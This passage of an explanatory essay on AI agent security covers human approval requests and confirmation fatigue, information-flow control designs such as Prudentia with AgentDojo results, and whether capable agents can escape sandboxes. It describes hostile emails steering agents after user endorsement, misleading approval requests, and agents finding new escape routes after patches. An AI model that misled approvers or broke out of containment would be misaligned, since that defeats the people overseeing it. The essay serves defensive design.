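Many of these designs ask a person to decide cases the policy doesn't settle. This safeguard weakens when the agent asks too often, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's permission requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on "confirmation fatigue", in which people stop considering each warning carefully.

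Kolluri and colleagues argue that information-flow control can reduce the number of requests, because software needs to ask only about actions it can't show to be safe. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. They compared four designs on AgentDojo using o3-mini:

| Design | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
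|---|---:|---:|
| A person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy checks added | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data rather than approve each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the user endorses a hostile email by mistake, the agent may carry out every task in it without asking again.

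The experiment counted the requests but didn't test whether people answered them correctly. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions, so their finding that no attacks succeeded may not hold when users are tired. Fewer requests should help, but even a careful person can approve the wrong action if the request is misleading, as GhostApproval showed.

Approval works best when the person can check something the agent couldn't have distorted. A request to isolate the payment server could show the original log entry, who could have written each field, and what would stop working. Tallam and Miller suggest letting read-only actions proceed after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before reversible changes, and requiring the strictest approval only for irreversible or external ones. That would keep the number of requests down, but it wouldn't protect against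 a wrongly dismissed alert.

### Could a capable agent escape anyway?

Some researchers argue that these controls will fail as agents get better at finding software flaws. The OpenAI incident supports this argument, because the agents found a new way out within days of OpenAI's repairs. Patching each flaw after an agent has used it is not enough.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should apply established security principles, such as least privilege, to shared services as well as to the sandbox. It acknowledges that this is difficult with large, general-purpose software.

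The reply is more convincing for small components than for whole systems. Garby and colleagues' proofs rule out a whole class of leaks in their interpreter, however capable the agent is. But the proofs assume that developers labelled the data correctly, and they don't cover the operating system or the services that the agent uses. A flaw in any of these could still let an agent escape.

Even an imperfect container can reduce harm if its failure doesn't expose everything else. A company could keep production passwords off the test network and require a separate login for each important system. An escaped agent would then have to defeat another control before it could reach production, which would give the company another chance to detect it.
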